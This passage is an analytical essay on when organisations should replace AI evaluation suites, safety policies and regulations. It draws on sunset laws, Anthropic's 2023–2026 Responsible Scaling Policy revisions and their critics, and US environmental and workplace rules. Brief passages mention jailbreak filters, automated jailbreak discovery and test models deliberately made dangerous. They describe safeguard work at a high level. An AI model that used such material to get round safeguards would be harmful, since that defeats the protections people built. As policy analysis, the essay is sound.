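In the earlier example of two suites, the old one brought $3m a year, the new one brought $4.5m, and the switch cost $4m. The table shows the gain from switching if each suite keeps its full value for a time and then becomes useless.

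| Old suite lasts | New suite lasts | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 years | $2m |
| 2 years | 2 years | −$1m |
| 1 year | 1 year | −$2.5m |
| 1 year | 2 years | $2m |
| 1 year | 4 years | $11m |

An evaluator has less reason to switch if progress shortens the lives of both suites equally, and more reason if the new suite would last well beyond the old one, because keeping the old suite would soon leave the evaluator with no useful tests. The decision depends on how much longer the new suite would last and how much switching costs.

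An evaluator should ask whether the new suite would fail for the same reason as the old one. A slightly harder set of questions may become obsolete only months after the set it replaces. A suite may last longer if the evaluator can keep adding longer tasks to it.

Even if the old suite is already useless, the new one has to last nearly 11 months to repay $4m. METR's January 2026 suite lasted less than ten months before its next overhaul. METR could still have been right to switch, because it reused most of its old tasks instead of building a whole suite from scratch. When regimes age this quickly, making replacement cheaper may be more useful than finding a slightly better regime.

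Pilots should also be shorter when progress is fast. If the time horizon in the pilot example is only two years, a one-year pilot leaves too little time to recover the $4m, even if the pilot succeeds. A two-month pilot costing $0.1m would still be worth $0.65m if it were equally reliable.

### Running both regimes for a time

Running the old and new regimes in parallel lets an organisation learn about the new one while keeping the protection of the old. Apollo Research's three-month trial of Inspect was a small version of this. The overlap can also serve as a bridging study.

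A parallel run is good at finding common problems, such as broken software or confusing tasks, but poor at comparing how well two regimes detect rare dangers. If one model in a hundred has a dangerous property and the evaluator tests five, the chance that any of them has it is only about 5%. The evaluator could add models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, though these may be easier to catch than a model that became dangerous by accident.

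A government can rarely apply two conflicting laws to the same company, but it can try a new approach on a small scale. Virginia, for example, tested a programme for reducing regulation at two state agencies. A regulator could also let companies choose between the old and new rules for a time. But companies that volunteer for the new rules may be unusually careful or find those rules unusually easy to meet, so their results could be misleading.

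An organisation that plans to run the old and new regimes in parallel should set an end date before it starts. Otherwise people who depend on each regime may resist closing it, and the organisation may keep paying for both.

### Exit conditions fixed in advance

An exit condition is a circumstance, chosen in advance, that would lead an organisation to drop its regime. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers of AI benchmarks plan for a benchmark's retirement when they create it. The plan should at least cover how to archive the data and code.

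Reasons for retiring a benchmark include saturation, leaked answers, wrong answers in the key, and tasks that no longer matter. One audit found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Developers can correct some faults and keep the rest of a benchmark, but an obsolete task usually means retiring the whole benchmark.

Agreeing early on the conditions for switching is useful because people may have strong reasons to resist a switch later. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark on which their models do well, and that the benchmark's developers may want to protect their earlier work and reputation. They therefore want governments and industry bodies to be able to retire benchmarks too, with a process for appeals.

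They do not propose numerical thresholds, and they prefer flexible guidance to rigid rules. Flexibility allows for unforeseen problems, but it also lets a reluctant developer argue that it is too early to switch. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by using a number, such as an 80% pass rate for the best public model, only to trigger a review. The reviewers could keep the suite but would have to explain why. The threshold should be well below saturation, to leave time to build a replacement.

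### Scheduled reviews and sunset clauses

A required review may never happen if nobody enforces it. Since 1980 the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required US federal agencies to review their rules periodically for their effects on small businesses. *The Benefits of HHS’s SUNSET Regulation* (Broughel, 2021) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services could identify only three final rules in the previous decade that resulted from these reviews. The department also estimated that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. Some reviews may have found nothing to change, but Broughel cites a study that attributes inconsistent compliance partly to the lack of a penalty.

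A sunset clause penalizes inaction by making a law or rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it. In January 2021, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a policy under which most of its roughly 18,000 regulations would expire after ten years if it had not assessed them. That October, under a new administration, the department proposed repealing the policy, arguing that so many reviews would take staff away from more important work.

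American states have more experience with sunsets. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982 (McMurtry, *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 2002). Some later repealed or substantially changed theirs. Texas has one of the more thorough procedures, described in the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). Each state agency evaluates itself, and then the staff of a separate commission analyse its performance and costs. The commission holds public hearings and recommends whether to keep, reform or abolish the agency. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes.

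Sunsets seem to make agencies review their rules. Missouri's rules expire if the responsible agency does not review them every five years. Broughel's *Evidence-Free Policymaking at the Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), which argues for sunsets, cites a Missouri official who told Broughel that agencies review every regulation under their control and that he knew of none that had expired under the law. The paper uses this as evidence that rules seldom lapse by accident, but the record would be the same if agencies filled in a form and renewed everything.

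Legislatures may ignore even a serious review. Hawaii's legislative auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop licensing barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature renewed the licences each time. Legislators may also have other uses for a review. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes sunset laws as a key tool that legislatures use to assert themselves against the executive.

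Statistical evidence on sunset provisions is limited; Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted a shortage of empirical studies despite a growing body of theory. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares the 50 American states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. This suggests that renewal is not always automatic, but having fewer rules is not necessarily better, particularly if the rules removed were preventing rare disasters.

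Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who used about 60 years of state data. They associate adopting sunset provisions with a 27% rise in GDP per head within ten years. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the estimate shrinks meaningfully when they exclude states without a close match. Their finding that the gains taper off after about five years is more useful here. Quandt attributes the tapering to early reviews clearing a backlog of poor programmes, after which agencies learn how to survive the process and it becomes routine.

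The evidence suggests that sunset clauses can produce real reviews at first, but that later reviews tend to become routine unless expiry is a credible threat. Quandt recommends requiring a vote for each renewal and forbidding automatic extensions. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes checking the actual costs and benefits of major rules after they take effect, starting with a pilot study to see whether such reviews work.

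A credible threat of expiry is dangerous if the regime is still needed. Suppose a safety law prevents $100m of expected harm a year, and there is a 5% chance that a deadlocked legislature lets it lapse for a year. The expected cost of the deadline is $5m. To justify the risk, the review would have to produce improvements worth more than $5m, net of its own costs.

Governments and companies can make a missed deadline less dangerous by changing what happens when it is missed. If a company has not reviewed its safety framework by the due date, the old safeguards could stay in force while the company loses permission to release a more capable model. Executives who want the release would then have a reason to finish the review, but also a reason to rush it, so someone outside their control should decide whether it is adequate.

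The interval between reviews should depend on how quickly the regime goes out of date. Broughel quotes a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States that found no strong analytical basis for the health department's choice of five or ten years. Ten years might suit a law on product labels, but an evaluation suite could go through several generations in that time.

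## Broken commitments as a cost of switching

An organisation that promises to keep a safety regime commits to keeping it even if leaving later looks better. Under the decision rule, however, the organisation compares the options afresh each time and leaves whenever leaving looks better. If everyone knows that it follows the rule, its promise seems to add nothing, because it will keep the regime only when it would have done so without the promise.

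Breaking a promise has future costs, which belong in the switching cost, K. People disagree about how large those costs are, as they did when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

### Time inconsistency

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce now but will not be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once people have built houses there, though, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying to defend houses it never wanted built, even though it chose sensibly at each step.

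A safety pledge can fail if people expect the company to break it. Suppose an AI company promises to delay its next model until its safeguards are ready. If people believe the promise, the company gains 8, because careful engineers join it and regulators trust it more. It loses 5 from the delay, so promising and keeping its word leaves it 3 better off. But once the engineers have joined, the company has the 8 whether or not it keeps its promise, and breaking the promise avoids the loss of 5. Anyone who expects the company to reason like this will not believe the promise, so the company never gets the 8 and ends up with 0 instead of 3.

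The company should therefore be willing to pay up to 3 for a way to bind itself to its promise, such as a contract with a penalty larger than 5. The decision rule supports this if the company applies it early enough, because the benefit of being believed is still in the future when it makes the promise.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow and difficult to change. But an AI company's board can usually rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, so only the fear of losing trust holds the company to it.

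### When the loss of trust is large enough

Let G be the company's gain from leaving a commitment and L what it loses each year, from next year onward, because people trust it less. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a benefit of 1 next year. The company gains by keeping the commitment if

G < L × δ / (1 − δ)

Suppose a company would gain G = 5 once by leaving a commitment, but lose L = 1 in every later period because others trust it less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is worth 9 today, so the company should keep the commitment. With a factor of 0.7, the loss is worth only 2.3, so the company should leave. The gain and the loss are equal at a factor of about 0.83.

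A company could have a discount factor of 0.7 without being unusually impatient if it sees a 30% chance each year of going bankrupt, or of AI changing the world so much that its old reputation stops mattering. A company that expects its future to be decided in the next few years has little reason to protect its reputation for the years after.

Trust may also recover. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss that lasts seven years totals 4.7, which is less than the gain of 5, so the company leaves, but it stays if the loss lasts eight years and totals 5.1. The gain from leaving can also grow. If a rival is about to release a stronger model and G rises from 5 to 10, even the patient company leaves. A pledge backed only by reputation is therefore most likely to fail when competition is fiercest, which is when a safety pledge matters most.

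These considerations cover only the company's own interests. If one company's broken promise makes governments doubt every company's promises, the other companies share the harm. But if the old commitment was making the world less safe, the public benefits when the company drops it, even if the company suffers for it.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined "AI safety levels" (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. These were if-then commitments. If a model had certain dangerous capabilities, it required certain safeguards, and Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were in place. ASL-3, the first level above its models at the time, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic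 also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In the same document, Anthropic said it expected most updates to the policy to be "incremental" and foresaw loosening it substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Short of such an emergency, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", according to a footnote. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

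*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out that the exception grew in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. Anthropic now said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This clause was still in a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in the same month that the company activated its ASL-3 protections.

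Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the version it replaced.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards not ready | Use interim measures or, failing those, withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equally capable models | No general commitment to pause |
| Models that help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |
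| Theft of models by states | Protection required once AI can dramatically speed up AI progress | Protection recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic will fund ambitious security research |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level | Threshold dropped |
| Publication | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

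Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worried Anthropic most.

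Anthropic (2026) lists three smaller revisions that followed by the end of May. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

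### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He never saw getting one company to pause alone as a central aim, and he regretted that Anthropic had let people think otherwise.

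Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy was that it distorted risk assessment. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause on its own, which he thought would badly hurt the company and do the public little good. Staff were therefore under great pressure to find that models fell below those thresholds. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself.

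Two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, in its judgment, crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Such pressure could affect a judgment like this. Staff had the same temptation as the bank's loan officers who avoided giving poor risk ratings, though that does not establish that they gave in to it. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and had an outsider make the judgment.

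Karnofsky also thought some of the targets were out of reach. The policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most advanced models from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build such protection that fast without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope, but neither created the urgency that a difficult but achievable target had created before.

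Some people asked why Anthropic had not waited until the old policy required a pause, in case the safeguards were ready by then. Karnofsky answered that the policy was already doing harm by distorting daily work on safeguards and risk assessment. He also expected a last-minute change to set a worse example for other companies than a reasoned one made in advance.

More generally, he wanted people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad or harmless in itself. He thought it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy hard to change. This is close to the decision rule, and his argument doesn't depend on how much work went into the old policy. But a revision's merits include its effect on whether people believe the next promise, so switching to a better policy can be a mistake if nobody trusts it.

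Karnofsky credited the old policy with making it much harder to trick Anthropic's models into bypassing their safeguards and helping with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had built filters to prevent this, and many departments had to cooperate to run them, handle customers' complaints about false alarms and decide who should be exempt. He doubted that the company would have managed this without a public target, though he was unsure that the result justified the effort. He was less sure that the policy had helped security, because he thought its focus on preventing theft of models might have drawn attention from more routine protections. He also liked Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards, because staff who proposed weakening a safeguard knew that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

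These products mostly survived. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to filters at least as robust as the original ones, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing safeguard. The company has since added to its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it set a goal in February to find jailbreaks by its own methods at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported meeting the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system.

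It is harder to know whether the new policy will produce the next such safeguard. Karnofsky believes the old policy worked mainly because everyone in the company knew its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and less because of the threat of a pause. The October result is some evidence for this, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

### What the critics say Anthropic gave up

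Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post from April 2026, collects many of the objections. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But he argued that people had relied on the commitments, and that breaking them had made trust and coordination harder among AI companies and between companies and governments.

Much of the dispute concerns what Anthropic had led people to believe. When someone complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said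 that he was describing what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment and that employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He disputed that this had made regulation less likely.

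Karnofsky accepted that the complaint about reliance was probably partly true, but he was surprised by how few people specified who had promised what and who had acted on it. The policy always allowed revisions, but someone who read in 2023 that most updates would be incremental could reasonably have expected new thresholds and better tests, not the end of the general commitment to pause.

Critics also question the value of later promises. Mowshowitz wrote that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and Habryka objected when Thomas described Anthropic as committed to the new reporting rules. If readers discount the whole new policy this way, they will discount its useful parts too. Williams and Freund add that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. Those companies might now cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their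 own promises, without adopting its Risk Reports.

Hardly any of these critics wanted Anthropic to honour the old policy regardless of the consequences. Habryka called it unworkable and said that abandoning it was right, but that people who break promises should answer for it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and came to view it more favourably. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would lose it its place at the frontier. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more, which they preferred. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so they had less trust to lose than a reader who took the pledge literally.

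Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for a long time at real cost. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's voluntary steps as first moves towards the legislation he wants. One step is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found two weeks so inadequate that he was almost speechless.

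The slowdown shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a standing commitment. But Anthropic can end a voluntary slowdown whenever it chooses, so outsiders can't rely on it as much as on a pledge they believe. Whether the slowdown counts against Mowshowitz's prediction will depend on how long it lasts and how much Anthropic gives up for it.

The broadest attack came the same month, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Quietly" poorly describes version 3.0, which Anthropic published with its reasons and a list of earlier changes, and which newspapers covered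 widely. The word fits version 2.2 somewhat better. In the month the ASL-3 standard came into use, a footnote in that version excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, though Anthropic disclosed this change too.

### Three reasons to keep a promise

People who object to a broken commitment may have any of three reasons in mind, and only one of them is a switching cost.

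The first is the future loss of trust. If engineers turn down jobs at Anthropic or regulators demand more proof from it because it changed its policy, those are future consequences of the change, so they belong in K.

The second is a duty to the people who relied on the promise. An engineer might have turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had said that it would pause if necessary. Any further harm the engineer will suffer from the change is a future cost and belongs in the comparison. But the engineer may also have a complaint that does not depend on future harm, which is that the company persuaded them to act on its word and then did not keep it. This complaint is a moral reason, and adding it to K would suggest that a large enough gain elsewhere cancels it. Someone who breaks a promise for an excellent reason usually still owes the other person an explanation, early warning and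 perhaps compensation.

Other considerations can outweigh the duty to keep a commitment. If Karnofsky is right that the old policy made Anthropic's work on safety worse, then keeping it would have failed the public it was supposed to protect. The strength of the duty also depends on what Anthropic said and to whom. If a recruiter assured an applicant that the company would pause, that applicant has a stronger claim than someone who read the policy online and noticed that the board could revise it.

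The third reason is the wish to vindicate past effort. Someone at Anthropic might have argued for keeping the old thresholds because staff had spent more than two years developing them. That is a sunk-cost reason, except in the special cases that Kelly and Nozick defend.

An extended invariance test can distinguish the three reasons. The table shows what happens to each one if a single fact changes and everything else stays the same.

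| Reason to keep the promise | The policy cost nothing to write | Nobody will learn of the breach | Nobody acted on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future loss of trust | Unchanged | Disappears | Remains, since onlookers still learn that the company breaks its word |
| Duty to those who relied on it | Unchanged | Unchanged | Disappears |
| Vindicating past effort | Disappears | Unchanged | Unchanged |

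Separating the loss of trust from the complaint about being misled clarifies part of the argument over Anthropic. Evidence that the new policy works better can outweigh a loss of trust, but it does not rebut a person's claim that Anthropic misled them. Even if that claim is justified, it does not show that the old policy was safer.

### Measuring the loss of trust

The number of people who signed the November statement is a poor measure of how much trust Anthropic lost by changing its policy. Some signatories never trusted Anthropic, and others object more to its pursuit of self-improving AI than to the policy change. Investors' behaviour is a poor measure too. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But investors mainly care whether the company will make money, and they may find it more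 attractive once it has given up a promise to stop.

Hiring records would be more useful. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices. The company could compare the share of new hires who named its safety policy as a reason for joining before and after February 2026, and check whether more safety researchers now decline its offers. Outsiders could compare how often governments and customers ask Anthropic and its rivals for independent checks. They could also look at whether other companies removed commitments to pause after Anthropic did, though the same competitive pressure might have led them to do so anyway.

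Forecasts would measure belief more directly. Researchers could ask people how likely Anthropic is to keep a specific new promise, such as the 14-day wait, and repeat the question over time. Suppose applicants used to give a typical safety pledge a 70% chance of being kept and now give it 50%. If a fully believed pledge is worth 8 to the company, as in the earlier example, a typical pledge's value has fallen from 5.6 to 4. For a company that makes one such pledge a year, L is 1.6.

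A before-and-after comparison would also pick up the effects of other events. Mowshowitz, for example, gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the US Department of War, which may have raised trust in the company while its new policy was lowering it. An experiment could separate the effect of a broken commitment from the effects of other events. Researchers would describe an invented company's new pledge to three randomly chosen groups of engineers or officials. One group would read that the company had kept its last pledge, another that it had revised the pledge early and explained why, and a third that it had used an escape clause at the last moment. The differences in how far each group believed the new pledge would show how much each kind of departure reduces trust.

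The comparison with a last-minute departure matters because Anthropic might have broken the old commitment later anyway. K should include only the trust it lost by changing in 2026 beyond what it would have lost otherwise. Suppose an early revision loses 1 unit of trust a year from next year onward, for a total of 9 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the company would certainly have broken the pledge two years later, with the same yearly loss, waiting would have reduced the total to 7.3. So the early revision protects trust only if a late breach would lose at least 23% more trust each year. Karnofsky's view implies that it would, and the experiment could test this.

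### Promises that allow for revision

A company can reduce the loss of trust by stating in advance when and how a commitment may change. Mowshowitz complains that a company should say from the start if a commitment depends on what others do. Version 3.0 does this for the remaining promises to delay, which cover fewer cases than the old commitment but let a reader see when they apply.

Advance notice would also help. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules take effect only after two years, so that officials could not use them to exploit current circumstances. Two years is too long for AI, but a three-month delay for any change that weakens a safeguard might be practical. Employees and partners would have time to object or change their plans, and a company could not drop a safeguard the week it became inconvenient. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a new version on the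 day it takes effect. It could have given notice of version 3.0 itself, because Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for a year and, according to Thomas, many employees had seen similar drafts for at least three months.

Delaying the replacement of a harmful rule prolongs the harm, so a company could allow a narrow exception for emergencies. Someone outside the company would need to decide what counts as an emergency, since the company would often have an interest in declaring one.

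## Repealing or delaying rules that firms have paid to meet

When a government repeals a rule, companies do not get back the money they spent complying with it. Evans, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Retrospective Analysis in an Era of Deregulation*, give this as one reason repealing a rule differs from never having adopted it. Another is that markets, technology and scientific knowledge may have changed in the meantime.

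Suppose a rule would make a factory install a $100m filter that costs $2m a year to run, lasts ten years and prevents $8m of harm a year. Ignoring discounting, the government should not adopt this rule, because it would cost $120m and prevent only $80m of harm. But if the government has adopted it and the factory has just installed the filter, repeal would save only the $20m of running costs and lose the $80m of protection, so the government should keep the rule, which is in the range of inertia. If the filter turned out to prevent only $1m of harm a year, the government should repeal the rule, even though the factory has spent $100m.

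The government should exempt new factories, because they have not yet bought a filter and would still have to pay the full cost. When an existing factory's filter wears out, replacing it also becomes a future cost, so the government should then let the rule lapse unless the figures have changed.

### The US mercury standards

In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the mercury and other toxic pollutants that coal- and oil-fired power stations could emit. It had forecast that compliance would cost $9.4bn in 2015 and bring benefits of $33bn to $90bn that year. Most of the benefits it could express in dollars came from reducing fine particles, which the equipment used to meet the limits also removes.

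By law, EPA may regulate these power stations only if it finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary". EPA has changed this finding, and the strictness of the limits, several times.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2012 | EPA adopts the limits. |
| 2015 | The Supreme Court rules that EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. |
| 2016 | EPA considers costs and confirms its decision. Power stations begin to comply. |
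| 2020 | EPA withdraws its finding but leaves the limits in place. |
| 2023 | EPA restores the finding. |
| 2024 | EPA tightens the limits, with compliance due in July 2027. |
| 2026 | EPA repeals its main 2024 changes. The 2012 limits remain. |

By 2018 power companies reported spending more than $18bn on compliance over several years, whereas the $9.4bn forecast was for a single year. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, $18bn comes to about $1.7bn a year, excluding running costs. EPA concluded in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023) that the forecast had probably been much too high, mainly because companies installed less equipment than expected and chose cheaper types. One cause was cheap natural gas, as coal supplied about a third of American electricity in 2015 rather than the nearly half EPA had expected.

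Evans and colleagues note that the equipment costs little to run compared with what it cost to install. Most of the cost of the standards had therefore already been paid when EPA withdrew its finding in 2020. But EPA justified the withdrawal by comparing the full cost, as forecast in 2011, mainly with the benefits of reducing mercury. The full cost was relevant to whether EPA should have started regulating, but only the running costs and any future investment were relevant to whether it should continue. Evans and colleagues complain that EPA did not clearly separate the two questions.

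EPA also gave less weight to the health benefits of reducing fine particles, because the standards did not target particles. In a comparison of future consequences, an illness counts the same whichever pollutant causes it. EPA valued the mercury reductions only by their effect on the IQ of children exposed through self-caught freshwater fish. By 2020, scientists knew more about how mercury reaches people through commercial seafood, and research had linked mercury to heart disease.

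The new science increased the likely benefits of the standards, but the decline of coal reduced both their benefits and their costs. Evans and colleagues therefore did not say whether repeal would be beneficial on balance. They wanted EPA to estimate the net benefit from 2020 onward.

The 2026 repeal was different because most companies had not yet had to spend money to meet the 2024 limits. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) estimates that repealing them will save $670m over the ten years from 2028, at a 3% discount rate. These are mostly future costs, so EPA was right to count them. But as Hart-Curran (2026) points out in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, EPA put no value on the harm to health or the climate. EPA expects the repeal to increase mercury emissions by 23% in 2030.

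In 2024 EPA valued the tighter limits' health benefits at $260m and their climate benefits at $130m. If repeal loses all of these benefits, it still saves a net $280m. Repeal is then worthwhile only if the harm from mercury and other toxic metals, which EPA did not put a dollar value on even in 2024, is below $280m. This break-even figure is rough because the two sets of estimates use different assumptions.

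People who opposed the repeal told EPA that 93% of the industry already met the 2024 limit on particles. EPA replied that this did not make the limit's high cost per pound of pollution reasonable. The reply is partly right, because plants that already meet the limit would pay little more to comply, and most of the cost and benefit would come from the other 7%. But the limit would also have stopped the cleaner plants from letting their emissions rise again. Hart-Curran expects opponents of the repeal to point out in court that EPA could have considered a limit between the old and new ones. The repeal took effect on 27 April 2026, and a legal filing published by Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, challenges it.

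### Why utilities defended a rule they had fought

Power companies went to court to stop the 2012 standards. But in July 2018 their trade groups asked EPA to leave the standards in place, explaining that every affected plant had complied and the equipment was working (Reilly, *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule*, 2018). American Electric Power, Duke Energy and others also told EPA that they could not recoup their spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018).

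The utilities had future income to protect, so this was not the sunk-cost fallacy that the headline suggests. In many American states, a public commission sets a utility's prices and lets it charge customers for investments that the commission considers necessary. Suppose a utility has spent $500m on pollution controls and still has $400m to collect from customers. If EPA dropped the standards, customers could argue that the controls were no longer necessary. Even a 10% chance that the commission would agree means an expected loss of $40m. The utility can usually charge customers for running costs too, so repeal would save the company very little.

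The $400m depends on what the utility originally paid, but this reason still passes the invariance test because the right to collect the money is part of the present state, like the tax saving on an old asset.

Utilities also benefit from knowing whether a rule will survive, because they plan power stations decades ahead and may otherwise have to prepare for both outcomes. Richard Revesz, a law professor who had sided with EPA in court, told Reilly that the utilities probably wanted to make sure they could recover their costs and were worried about continued legal uncertainty.

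A company that has complied may also want its rivals to face the same costs. Revesz did not mention this motive. It was probably weak here, because by 2018 nearly all coal plants had complied or closed. The standards could still have discouraged owners from reopening closed plants, which would have competed with those still running.

The table separates what these reasons are worth to a utility from what they are worth to society.

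| Reason to keep the standards | Value to the utility | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering costs from customers | Large | Mostly none, because customers lose what shareholders gain |
| Certainty | Less replanning | The same saving, plus similar savings elsewhere |
| Rivals' costs | Higher prices or more sales | None, or a loss if the rule keeps out cheaper producers |
| Less pollution | Little | The main benefit |

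The utilities' support was therefore almost no evidence about the health benefits. It was not even strong evidence that the equipment was cheap to run, since customers paid the running costs.

### The US cotton dust standard

Companies that have complied with a rule may also defend it when relaxing it would benefit society. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited textile workers' exposure to cotton dust, which causes lung disease. Economists in the Carter White House thought the standard cost too much for what it achieved. The textile industry challenged it all the way to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981.

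The Reagan administration then reconsidered the standard, and OSHA asked the economist Kip Viscusi to estimate the benefits of the alternatives. In an article for the Cato Institute, Viscusi and a co-author recall that relaxing the standard would have been "clearly desirable" based on its costs and benefits. But the more technologically advanced firms had already complied. They opposed any relaxation, and the initiative stopped.

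Suppose six of ten textile mills have installed dust controls. Exempting the other four would save them $20m and cause $12m of extra illness among their workers. It would also let them undercut the six, which would lose $15m in profits. The other mills and their customers would gain that $15m, so it is not a loss to society. On these figures, society would gain $8m from the exemption, but the six mills would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

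This reasoning is based on the premise that a saving for mill owners can make up for illness among their workers, which many people would dispute. The Supreme Court had ruled that the law required OSHA to protect workers as far as was feasible, without weighing costs against benefits. The account of what stopped the relaxation also comes from Viscusi. If it is accurate, the mills that had complied got their way for a reason unrelated to workers' health. The policy that the utilities favoured for private reasons, by contrast, may also have served the public's interest in cleaner air.

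### Six studies of repeal

In 2018 Resources for the Future, an American research institute, estimated the effects of repealing six energy rules. Two limited methane from oil and gas production, two covered offshore drilling, one covered gas pipelines, and one covered the railway tank cars that carry oil. The institute started with each agency's original analysis, updated the forecasts and science, and removed the costs and benefits that repeal could no longer change. It then compared the costs that repeal would still save with the benefits that would be lost.

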